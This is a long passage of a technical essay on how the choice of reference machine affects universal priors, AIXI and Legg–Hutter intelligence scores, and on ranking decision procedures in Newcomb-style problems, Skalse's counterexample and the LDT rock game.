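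### Short translations to and from an agreed machine

A simpler proposal is to start with a machine U that everyone accepts, and to admit another machine U′ only if each can simulate the other with a short program. This should prevent U′ from giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments. Leike and Hutter calculated how long these simulation programs would be for their own rigged machines. The table gives upper bounds on the number of extra bits needed.

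| Rigged machine | To run it on U | To run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior, policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself. For an agent that lives a million steps, running U on the indifference machine takes a million extra bits, so the proposal excludes that machine. The requirement has to apply in both directions, though, because a million has a short description and so running the indifference machine on U takes few bits.

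The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so running U on it takes seven bits. The number of bits needed to run it on U is mainly the complexity of the policy that the prior enforces, which is small for a policy such as "always take both boxes" or "do nothing".

The figure of seven bits is slightly too low for the weights in Leike and Hutter's proof. Their mixture is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ν is the threatening environment and ξ is the mixture for U. With ε = 0.01, ξ has weight 0.005, and log₂(1/0.005) is about 7.6, so this version needs eight bits.

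A small change to the machine brings the number of extra bits needed to simulate U back down to seven. If a program begins with seven 0s, the new machine runs the rest of it as U would, and it runs ν for all other programs. Then ξ has a weight of 1/128 and ν has 127/128. Departing from π is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008, so the agent still follows π whenever doing so is worth more than 0.01.

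A stricter limit would weaken the dogma. If running U could take no more than three bits, ξ would keep at least an eighth of the weight, and this construction would guarantee obedience only while π seemed worth more than 0.125. But hardly any two ordinary programming languages are within three bits of each other.

A limit loose enough for ordinary languages also allows much stronger dogmas. To make AIXI copy a policy for 90 steps whatever happens, the threshold must be below the policy's value after any possible history of that length. With two possible percepts, a program can specify such a history in 90 bits plus some overhead, and then give a reward of 1 forever. The policy's value after that history is therefore at least about 2^(−90), reduced somewhat by the overhead. A machine with a threshold that low needs little more than 90 extra bits to run U, as long as the overhead is small.

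Leike and Hutter object that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of U. If U were the dogmatic machine, that machine would pass perfectly, since a machine needs no translation to run its own programs. Müller's random walk was meant to avoid this by comparing all machines with one another instead of with a chosen standard.

### Agreeing on a language

Andrei Kolmogorov, who introduced his measure of complexity in 1965, doubted that anyone could choose a reference machine non-arbitrarily. He expected the complexity values from reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, a difference that hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reviews later attempts to make the choice less arbitrary.

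One attempt to narrow the choice is to tighten the definition of a universal machine. Kolmogorov required only that the machine be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff also required that for every other machine there be a fixed string that, placed in front of any program, makes the universal machine behave as the other machine would on that program. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can be optimal but can't meet Solomonoff's requirement.

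Bauwens and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement excludes some machines but no complexity functions. On an optimal machine, a program that starts with a thousand 0s is never the shortest for its output, because a shorter program can encode the thousand 0s compactly and then give the rest. One can therefore make all programs that start this way simulate a machine that meets Solomonoff's requirement, without changing the complexity of anything. A similar proof covers the kind of complexity used in the weights 2^(−K(ν)), so requiring Solomonoff's definition rules out none of those priors.

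The alternative is for everyone to adopt one particular language. As Bauwens and colleagues say, "x is simpler than y" would then have an objective meaning, even if a somewhat arbitrary one. There are several candidates:

- In 1977 Leonid Levin described a concrete construction. He thought its complexities would differ from those of other natural methods by a few hundred bits at most, and perhaps by only several tens.
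- Gregory Chaitin later built a universal machine around a version of the programming language LISP.
- John Tromp used combinatory logic, a very small formal language, in which a universal program takes only 425 bits.

Bauwens and colleagues report that hardly anyone has used Levin's or Chaitin's machine since. Description lengths differ more between ordinary programming languages. An interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which suggests differences of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

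Levin saw that a difference of even a few hundred bits could be too large, because complexity often appears as an exponent. In such cases, he thought tens of bits were the most one could accept. He would have liked to reduce the difference to a few bits, but this would need a very precise idea of what "natural" means. Complexity is an exponent in the weights of environments, so a difference of 300 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. For N and N′, a difference of one bit is enough to change which disposition has the higher average winnings.

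Agreement on a reference machine would therefore have to be exact to be useful here. If everyone adopted Tromp's language, someone might find that its shortest program for N is one bit shorter than its shortest program for N′, and one-boxing would then score higher across the two. But the language is based on combinatory logic, which has no connection with how common the two kinds of predictor are. A convention makes scores comparable, as an agreed unit of length does for measurements, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act on them.

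Bauwens and colleagues also show how easy it is to design a machine with convenient properties. Let A be any computable transformation, and define a machine U′ that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, U′ runs the rest of the program on U. If the bit is 0, U′ runs the rest of the program on itself and applies A to the output. An object's complexity is then at most one bit higher on U′ than on U, and applying A to an object raises its complexity on U′ by at most one bit.

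If A swaps the payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing, the complexities of N and N′ on this machine differ by at most one bit. If we consider only these two environments, the probability p of the ordinary predictor must then be between 1/3 and 2/3. This is a great improvement on a machine that reserves the program 0 for N. But the threshold of 0.5005 lies within that range, so either disposition could still have the higher expected payoff.

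### Averaging over all machines

Instead of choosing one machine, one could give some weight to each. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a predictor with a hyperprior, which is a distribution over universal machines. The predictor averages the probabilities that the machines assign:

P(x) = Σ H(U) · P_U(x), summed over every universal machine U,

where H(U) is the weight of machine U. Young proves that the priors one can get in this way are exactly the universal priors one could already get from single machines.

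Half of the proof is simple, because each machine's prior is a weighted average over all computable sources, and an average of such priors is one too. For the other half, Young starts with any universal mixture ξ and any average c of mixtures. Since c is itself one of the sources in ξ, taking a little weight away from c within ξ gives a slightly different universal mixture ξ′. Young then defines a new hyperprior that gives ξ′ nearly all the weight and spreads the small remainder as c does. The remainder restores the weight taken from c, so the resulting average is exactly ξ.

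Young's theorem is about predicting sequences, but it has a clear consequence for agents. If a hyperprior puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on a dogmatic machine, the resulting average is almost as dogmatic as that machine. Avoiding this would require a fair way to spread the weight over machines. There is no uniform distribution over infinitely many machines, so Müller tried to use a stationary distribution instead. Young infers that if some universal machines are especially suitable for induction, singling them out requires something more specific than averaging with arbitrary weights.

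One advantage of a hyperprior is that it can learn from a collection of separate sequences, in effect shifting weight toward better machines as data accumulate. If it gives the true source a weight of 2^(−20), the predictor's total log loss over the collection exceeds the source's by less than 20 bits, so the average excess per sequence tends to zero as the collection grows.

This doesn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because nothing it observes while it obeys the dogma can shift weight from the dogmatic machine to the ordinary one.

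### The machine as background knowledge

An older approach is to choose a reference machine that reflects what one already knows, instead of looking for a neutral one. For example, someone with good evidence that the world obeys Newton's laws can sensibly choose a language with a built-in command for them, so that environments that obey those laws have short programs.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* develops this idea by giving a fixed universal machine a second tape that contains all the information available to the predictor. The paper calls this combination an "information vantage point". The complexity of an object is then roughly the length of the shortest directions for finding or producing it. To specify *Hamlet*, someone without other resources might need a compressed copy of the text. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command,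 and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

According to the paper, this removes most of the worry about choosing the wrong machine. If a better language is available, an interpreter for it will be somewhere on the tape, and a program can refer to its location instead of including a copy. However, more data alone does not help. For example, the imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book, but directions to a particular book would generally be as long as the book.

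The fixed machine that reads the tape still matters, because one could build a dogmatic machine that uses all human knowledge as long as the agent follows π, but gives the agent a reward of 0 forever once it departs from π. Records of other people who departed from π without harm would not refute this threat, because it applies only to the agent.

Information can also be easy to find without being evidence. Someone with access to the web can specify N with the words "Newcomb's problem", but specifying N′ also requires an instruction to swap the payoffs. N therefore tends to get more weight, but only because philosophers have written more about it.

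The more general objection is that relying on background knowledge makes the prior subjective, when its universality was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Sterkenburg observes that the argument for universal priors, that they are reliable for all computable sources, supports all of them equally. Any case for a particular machine needs a different argument, and he suspects that it will amount to a case for a particular inductive bias, a tendency to favour some hypotheses before seeing the data. He thinks it more useful to examine that bias directly than to present it as an approximation to a universal ideal. He notes that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and resource limits that make the method count as such an approximation.

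Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma posed by the philosopher Sven Neth. When critics object that the predictions of Solomonoff's theory are incomputable, its defenders point to computable approximations. When critics object to the choice of machine, defenders reply that all universal predictors agree in the long run. But the approximations need not agree in the long run, so defenders can't rely on both answers at once.

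*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* largely accepts the loss of objectivity, since it explicitly gives up an absolute notion of simplicity. This position is defensible and suits a predictor with good information, but it means abandoning Hutter's description of AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters. Two agents with different information could each score poorly under the other's prior.

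### Counting only what every machine agrees on

One can also leave the machine unspecified and rely only on conclusions that don't depend on it. This is close to normal practice in the mathematics of complexity. *Law without law* (2017), for example, picks an arbitrary universal machine and notes that any other would give the same probabilities up to a constant factor.

McQueen and Müller (2026) make this practice a rule in *Realism about the external world*. They debate Algorithmic Idealism, which Müller defends and McQueen criticises. It holds that first-person states are more fundamental than the physical world, and that a universal prior gives the chance of moving from one such state to the next. Only statistical claims that are the same for every universal machine count as predictions of the theory. The machine must also stay fixed as the data grow, so one cannot choose a new machine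 to suit each sequence.

McQueen and Müller consider agreement up to a constant factor surprisingly strong, and contrast it with two nearly identical coins, one fair and one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The second coin is about 400 million times as likely as the first to produce a run of 1,000 heads, and the ratio keeps growing with longer runs. But the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to a sequence stays within fixed limits, however long the sequence is. The theory's predictions therefore mainly concern states that contain a lot of information. McQueen and Müller admit that there is no exact rule for how much is enough, but point out that physicists also use approximations that hold when some quantity is "small", without defining exactly how small.

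The rule works well for long-run prediction, but it leaves Legg–Hutter scores with no rankings. If two policies choose different actions after some history that both could produce, while there are still rewards to earn, then each has a buddy environment in which it earns more than the other. Hibbard's construction provides one universal machine on which the first policy's buddy environment determines the ranking, and another on which the second policy's does. The ranking of any two such policies therefore depends on the universal machine, including the ranking of one-boxing and two-boxing.

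## Can any procedure be best when environments can predict it?

Unlike No-mega, the environments in the theory of AIXI can't read an agent's policy. An environment may contain a copy of some computable policy, as the threatening environment behind the dogmatic prior does, but the copy is a fixed part of the environment. Suppose an environment runs a copy of policy π to determine whether π would pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, and gives a reward of 1 if π would refuse. Every agent in that environment gets the same reward, whether or not the agent itself would pay, so no policy does better than another.

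Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves that an agent may be unable to guarantee a good choice when a predictor has access to its beliefs about itself. A player picks one of n boxes. The predictor works out the probability she assigns to picking each box, and puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box to which she assigns 1/n or less. At least one box always qualifies, because the probabilities add up to 1. With two boxes, a player who is 80 per cent sure that she will pick box 1 can infer that the prize is in box 2, which she gives herself only a 20 per cent chance of picking. If she becomes 80 per cent sure of picking box 2 instead, the prize is in box 1. However she makes up her mind, she gives herself a chance of at least 1 − 1/n of picking a box that she believes is empty.

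This theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because, as Hoang explains, the reward for an action in AIXI's framework can't depend on how likely the agent was to take that action.

### Predictors that AIXI cannot consider

Computability also limits AIXI, which considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that an environment containing another AIXI therefore lies outside the class, so AIXI gives it no weight.

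This does no harm in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, because a perfect predictor of AIXI pays exactly what the simple environment N pays, and AIXI does consider N. It can do harm when the prediction affects something else, for example when the predictor shows AIXI a forecast of its own later choices, or when the opponent in a game is another AIXI. In such cases, the theorem that AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth no longer applies.

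Game theorists met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and always respond optimally to their beliefs. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who give every strategy in the set positive probability.

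*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round t, or until its opponent defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so both players can have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set of strategies they consider. Adding that response to the set changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may also be missing from the set.

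The solution uses a reflective oracle, which programs can query about themselves. AIQI also relies on one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare an oracle to a book of answers to questions that we couldn't answer before. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. A program could ask the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If this program asks with p = 1/2, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so the random answer is allowed.

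With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues built a set that contains every computable policy as well as the optimal responses of agents that consider the whole set. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can approximate them ever more closely but can't tell how close it is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

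A grain of truth is not enough when the players don't know the game, because a dogmatic prior can still stop a Bayesian agent from exploring. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling for unknown games and prove that agents that use it come close to a Nash equilibrium.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In these solutions, an agent still treats its own policy as outside the world it is trying to predict. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider the most direct remedy, which they call joint AIXI. It applies an ordinary universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both.

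Joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percepts tends to zero. An adversary has to choose this sequence, which no program can compute, and joint AIXI might never produce it on its own. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic environment in the class. They prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, whose behaviour lies within its own hypothesis class. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

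*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two ideas. Its agents assign weights to universes, each describing the agent together with its surroundings. If the agent and its surroundings can both run on machines with the same reflective oracle, the universe that contains them is in the agent's hypothesis class. The agent's forecasts, including those of its own actions, then converge to the truth. Such a universe can even run the agent's program on a history that never occurs, as No-mega does.

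These agents also treat their own actions as evidence about other agents. An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy can cooperate on the grounds that the copy will do the same. But whether this happens depends on the prior. In one example, two agents who care only about the next reward each give an initial weight α to the hypothesis that the opponent's move always matches their own. Let m be the probability, under their other hypotheses, that the opponent would keep defecting forever if both players defected. The agents settle on cooperation if

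α > m/(1 + m),

and on defection if α is smaller. With m = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2.

The dogmatic prior is a problem here too. For any set of deterministic policies in any environment, however bad the policies are, some beliefs make each policy look like the best response, and nothing the agents experience contradicts those beliefs. There is also a reference machine on which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never comes to act as well as its own beliefs would allow.

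### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, change the environments instead of the agent's beliefs. An extended environment takes the agent's policy as input along with the history, so it can simulate the agent and base rewards on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

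In their "Tempting Button" example, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment works out whether the agent would push a button if there were one, and gives −1 if it would and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always pushes earns an average of

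0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · (−1) = −0.5

per room, and an agent that never pushes earns 0.5. Yet each push brings a reward immediately and has no bad consequences later, so an agent that learns only from what follows its actions will learn to push. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning programs for 100,000 steps. The best averaged about −0.24 per step, and the other three between −0.45 and −0.50.

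Like a payment to Omega, leaving the button alone lowers the agent's reward now and raises it in situations where the agent has no such choice. In the reverse environment, a room without a button gives a reward of 1 to agents that would push and −1 to those that wouldn't. Always pushing earns 1 per room there, and never pushing earns −1. Never pushing is better on average only if the original environment has a probability above 2/3.

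To grade agents across all such environments, Alexander and colleagues modify the Legg–Hutter score:

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every suitable extended environment μ.

Here V is the agent's total reward, and an environment is suitable if it is computable and gives every computable agent a total between −1 and 1. The score applies only to computable agents, because a computable environment must be able to simulate them.

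The original Legg–Hutter score is the same for any two agents that act alike in every history they can reach, but the new score can differ between them. Suppose two agents always take action a, but if they found that they had already taken action b, one would take b again and the other would return to a. Neither agent ever takes b, so this situation can't arise, but an extended environment can simulate it and give a reward of 1 to the agent that would return to a and 0 to the other. If the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, the two agents' scores are far apart.

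Alexander and colleagues describe a "reality check", which makes an agent examine its history before acting. If the history contains an action the agent would not have taken, the agent repeats its first action from then on. Such a history never occurs in ordinary deterministic environments, so the check does not reduce the agent's performance there. But it simplifies the agent's hypothetical behaviour, which makes some extended environments easier to learn. In an experiment, two learning programs had to balance a pole on a cart and also act as they would have acted if all their past rewards had been zero. The reality check clearly improved the results of both.

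Whether the reality check raises the overall score depends on the reference machine, because other extended environments could punish agents for freezing. Alexander and colleagues find such environments contrived, but they concede that nobody knows what makes a reference machine natural. They also remark that one-boxing is clearly optimal when Newcomb's problem is written as an extended environment. This holds for the ordinary predictor, but two-boxing is just as clearly optimal when the environment contains the anti-predictor instead.

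### A problem for every decision theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a problem that produces such a reversal without using any information about the player. Let X be any decision theory. The player may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it, and is empty if X permits taking it. The player knows all this.

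Whatever X recommends, some rival theory does at least as well and usually better.

| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only a fair coin toss between them | Empty | $500 on average | $1,000 |

If X permits either box, a lucky follower may do as well as the rival. Skalse describes this follower as taking a full opaque box, but the stated rule leaves that box empty, so the follower has to take the transparent one to do so. Either way, following X does not guarantee the best result. Adding an instruction for this problem to X produces a new theory, and the same construction yields a new problem for that theory. The construction also works for theories that need a prior, with the opaque box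 holding $2,000 if X forbids players with prior D from taking it.

The environment that Lattimore and Hutter used against computable policies works similarly, since it runs a policy's program and rewards any action other than the one the program outputs. In Skalse's problem, however, the player also knows how the boxes were filled. A player who knows that X recommends the transparent box can infer that the opaque one holds $2,000, and so has a very good reason to take it. But if X permitted taking the opaque box for that reason, the box would be empty.

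A reflective oracle could remove the rival's advantage if the rule were slightly different. Suppose X maximises expected winnings, and the opaque box is full if the oracle answers that X is more likely to take the transparent one. If X favoured either box, the other would be the better choice, so the only consistent outcome is that X takes each box half the time and the oracle answers by coin toss. The opaque box is then worth $1,000 on average, the same as the transparent box, and no rival can expect more than X does. This doesn't work under Skalse's rule, because the opaque box is empty if the theory permits taking it, and a theory that tosses a coin does.

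Skalse considers three replies, the first being that the problem is unfair. Anyone who objects this way needs a principle that excludes the problem, and the obvious principles don't. A player can win by choosing differently from X. The boxes are the same for every player, and the payoff depends only on which box the player takes. A causal decision theorist who loses money in Newcomb's problem can say that one-boxers were offered more, but a follower of X can't say this, because a player who chose differently had the same options. The problem also doesn't require anyone to predict the player, only to compute what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use X.

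Another reply is that the follower of X and the rival face different problems. Their boxes are identical and they see the same things, but if each knows which theory she follows, they have different beliefs about what they will do. One could insist that only players with identical beliefs face the same problem, but this would also rule out some familiar comparisons. In Newcomb's problem, a causal and an evidential decision theorist who know their own theories can predict their own choices and infer what the opaque box contains. Their beliefs would then differ too, so under this requirement the evidential theorist's larger winnings would not show that she handled the same problem better.

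Finally, one could say that X is right to recommend the transparent box even though a rival earns more. If X recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing, so $1,000 is the most X can get them. Many philosophers already accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that being irrational would sometimes be better. But the rival who takes $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The right choice would then depend on which theory one already follows, which Skalse suspects amounts to saying that the two players face different problems.

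The last reply seems to me to concede too much to restore a ranking. If each theory is right for its own followers, we can't tell which theory to adopt by comparing their winnings.

### A rock that wins $9

A LessWrong post, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, reaches a similar conclusion through a two-player game. It argues mainly against logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. LDT agents are supposed to do well in bargaining because others can foresee that they will refuse bad offers. In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the split, in which case both get nothing. According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a causal or evidential decision theorist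 who can simulate an LDT agent will find that it rejects anything below $9, and will therefore offer $9.

In the post's symmetrical version of the game, each player names a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the two numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. When two LDT agents play, neither can expect more than $5, because their positions are identical and the total payout never exceeds $10. If a rock with "$9" painted on it replaces one of the agents, the other agent can't influence the rock, so it names $1 and the rock gets $9.

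An LDT agent can't copy this success by deciding to act like the rock or by building a robot that always names $9. Its opponent would see why the agent or robot kept naming $9 and would refuse to give in.

The argument extends to any agent A, depending on how A plays against the rock.

- If A always names $1 against the rock, let the problem be a game against A. The rock gets $9 in this problem, while A gets at most $5 on average.
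- If A sometimes names more than $1, let the problem be a game against the rock. A then gets less than $1 on average, while a rock marked "$1" always gets $1.

Some commenters pointed to a version of LDT that responds to greedy demands at random. Suppose it names $1 against the $9 rock with a probability just under 5/9, and otherwise names more. The rock then averages just under $5, so it no longer beats an even split. But this agent falls under the other case, because it averages about $0.55 against a real rock, less than the rock marked "$1" gets.

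Another commenter noted that two $9 rocks get nothing when they play each other. This is a weakness of the rock, but the argument needs only one problem in which the rock beats A. Someone else compared the rock to a winning lottery ticket, which wasn't a rational purchase just because it won. The author replied that the agents know the game and their opponent, so the result doesn't depend on luck. A further objection was that a rock has no preferences and gains nothing by winning, and that if somebody painted the number on it to win, the real opponent is that person. This casts doubt on calling the rock rational, but it doesn't change how much money each player would collect in the same position.

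### What counts as a fair problem?

Supporters of LDT have a principle for excluding some problems as unfair. *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017) calls a problem fair if an agent's payoff depends only on its choices and policies, not directly on the algorithm that produces them. For example, a problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair, but it would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents that choose X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, since an agent that chose X for another reason would get nothing.

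Skalse's problem is fair by this definition. The rule for filling the opaque box mentions theory X, but once the box is full or empty, every player who takes it gets the same amount. One could tighten the definition by banning any mention of a theory. If nobody mentioned X and the player knew that the opaque box held $2,000, she would take it and there would be no puzzle. The puzzle comes from what the player knows about the boxes, which the definition leaves out because it concerns only payoffs.

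One commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* pointed out that the game in which a rock beats an LDT agent is unfair. The LDT agent gives in to a natural rock but not to an agent that has turned itself into one, so the two get different payoffs even though they have the same policy of always naming $9. The post's author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is unfair, LDT should not count as a fair agent either. It could not then be called the best fair agent, even if it could beat all the fair ones.

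The general argument still holds in part. A game against a rock is always fair, since the rock's number is the same whoever is playing. A game against agent A is fair if A responds only to the other player's policy. Every agent that responds only to policies therefore loses to some rival in a fair problem, whichever of the two cases it falls under. Only an agent that examines how its opponents came to have their policies can avoid this argument by appealing to the definition of fairness, and Skalse's problem still applies to that agent.

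Under this definition, Hoang's predictor is unfair because two players with the same policy can have different opinions about what they will do. A predictor that used the policy's actual probabilities would be fair, but no policy could win the prize more than 1/n of the time. The Tempting Button is fair because it responds to what the agent would do, not to why. Every environment in Υ_ext is also fair, since Alexander and colleagues require each one to respond identically to all programs that produce the same policy. Another of their examples rewards an agent for acting as it would if it learned half as fast. This environment is unfair because two programs with the same policy could have different learning rates.

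Anti-predictors are as fair as ordinary predictors. Let d be the disposition that the predictor reads and a the action that the player takes. The payoffs in dollars are

ordinary predictor: 1,000,000 if d is one-boxing, plus 1,000 if a is two-boxing;

anti-predictor: 1,000,000 if d is two-boxing, plus 1,000 if a is two-boxing.

Both formulas contain only d and a. Neither predictor responds to whether the player is a causal or an evidential decision theorist, or to how she reached her decision. A definition based only on what payoffs depend on must therefore admit both problems or exclude both. Excluding both would remove Newcomb's problem, the main example that supporters of LDT want to keep. No-mega also meets such a definition, because it reads the same disposition to pay that Omega reads.

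The definition of a fair problem also provides the symmetry that no-free-lunch theorems need. If a fair problem assigns payoffs to a finite set of policies, permuting those payoffs among the policies gives another fair problem, because the result still depends only on the policy. When all permutations are weighted equally, every policy has the same average payoff.

Fairness helps a player who knows which problem she faces before any predictor examines her. Except in cases like Skalse's, she can compare the payoffs of the available policies and adopt the best. If she doesn't know which predictor she will face, the definition of fairness gives her no reason to expect one predictor more than the other. One could narrow the definition to admit only predictors that reward one-boxing, but one-boxers would then win because of how the problems were chosen.

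## How can decision procedures be ranked if no prior is privileged?

Decision theory has several rules for choosing between options whose results depend on something unknown, and some of them need no prior. The rules are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a player must settle on a disposition to one-box or two-box before meeting a predictor, which is the ordinary predictor with probability p and the anti-predictor otherwise. One-boxing earns 1,000,000p dollars on average, and two-boxing earns 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000.

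Almost everyone agrees that the first step is to discard any option that is not Pareto optimal, as the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) advise in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. This removes neither disposition, since each does better than the other with one of the predictors. Dominitz and Manski add that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

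The table shows each rule applied to the player's choice. Greatest regret is the most an option can fall short of the best one, so smaller figures are better.

| Rule | Values of p considered | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Preferred disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prior | 2/3 | $666,667 | $334,333 | One-boxing |
| One prior | 1/3 | $333,333 | $667,667 | Two-boxing |
| Agreement of all priors in a set | 0.6 to 1 | $600,000 to $1,000,000 | $401,000 to $1,000 | One-boxing |
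| Agreement of all priors in a set | 0.4 to 0.7 | $400,000 to $700,000 | $601,000 to $301,000 | No verdict |
| Worst case | 0 to 1 | $0 | $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| Greatest regret | 0 to 1 | $1,001,000 | $999,000 | Two-boxing |
| Stipulated problem | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxing |
| Stipulated problem | 0 | $0 | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing |

### Fixing one prior

A single value of p gives a ranking unless it is exactly 0.5005. If the program for the ordinary predictor is one bit shorter than the program for the anti-predictor, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the ordinary predictor, and one-boxing ranks higher. But a reference machine that swaps the ordinary version N and its mirror image N′, like the renamed machines in Müller's proof, reverses the lengths. Both machines assign the same complexity to every other environment, so a player can't use those environments to choose between them.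 The search for a natural machine has not settled such cases.

Dominitz and Manski object to the Legg–Hutter score because it weights environments by simplicity. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. In their view, simple things such as particles and complex things such as galaxies coexist throughout nature. They also call simplicity vague and say people interpret it very differently. This objection is weaker against Kolmogorov complexity, which is exact once one has chosen a machine, but an exact definition doesn't show that the weights match how likely the environments are.

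A subjective Bayesian can reply that the prior represents what the player believes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this defence for learning algorithms. If a prior represents someone's beliefs, that person must believe that Bayesian learning with it leads to the best predictions. They note that most practitioners choose their priors more pragmatically, partly for ease of calculation. These practitioners can't claim that the method is optimal by their own beliefs, but they can often prove that it will eventually predict about as well as the best hypothesis in the model. This guarantee is little help in a single round of Newcomb's problem, where the player has to choose before learning anything.

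Their idea of justifying a method relative to a model yields one ranking that holds for every p. A sensible procedure takes p as an input and picks the disposition with the higher expected winnings, while a perverse procedure picks the lower. At p = 2/3 the sensible procedure earns $666,667 and the perverse one $334,333. At p = 1/3 they earn $667,667 and $333,333. Changing the prior reverses the ranking of one-boxing and two-boxing, but the sensible procedure still earns more because it changes its choice when p changes.

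This ranking assumes that the player has the right value of p. If she believes that p is 2/3 when it is really 1/3, she one-boxes under the sensible procedure and earns $333,333, while the perverse procedure would have earned her $667,667. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this means she needs a general theory of the universe. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused David Hume of a logical slip in his argument against induction. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. Our player needs evidence about predictors, but does not have to defend a distribution over all computable environments. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that her assumption about predictors needs support too, and that this demand for support may never end, but they still find this approach closer to how people justify their conclusions in practice.

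### Requiring several priors to agree

Someone who can't defend an exact value of p may be able to defend a range. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Isaac Levi and Peter Walley with much of the groundwork for representing beliefs by sets of probabilities. A cautious rule ranks one option above another only if the first has higher expected winnings under every probability in the set. Expected winnings are linear in p, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. From 0.6 to 1, one-boxing leads by at least $199,000. From 0.4 to 0.7, two-boxing leads by $201,000 at one end and one-boxing by $399,000 at the other, so the rule ranks neither option first.

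The lack of a verdict is different from a tie, because adding a dollar to one of two tied options would make it the better one. Here, two-boxing would be better throughout the range only if the transparent box held more than $400,000.

Dominitz and Manski show how such ranges can come from incomplete data. Suppose a player has records of many predictors but knows the type of only 60 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of those are ordinary. If none of the remaining 40 per cent are ordinary, the overall share is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If all of them are, it is 0.94. One-boxing is the better choice throughout this range. But if she knows the type of only half the predictors, the range becomes 0.45 to 0.95, which doesn't settle which choice is better. More records would not narrow this range if half the types were still unknown.

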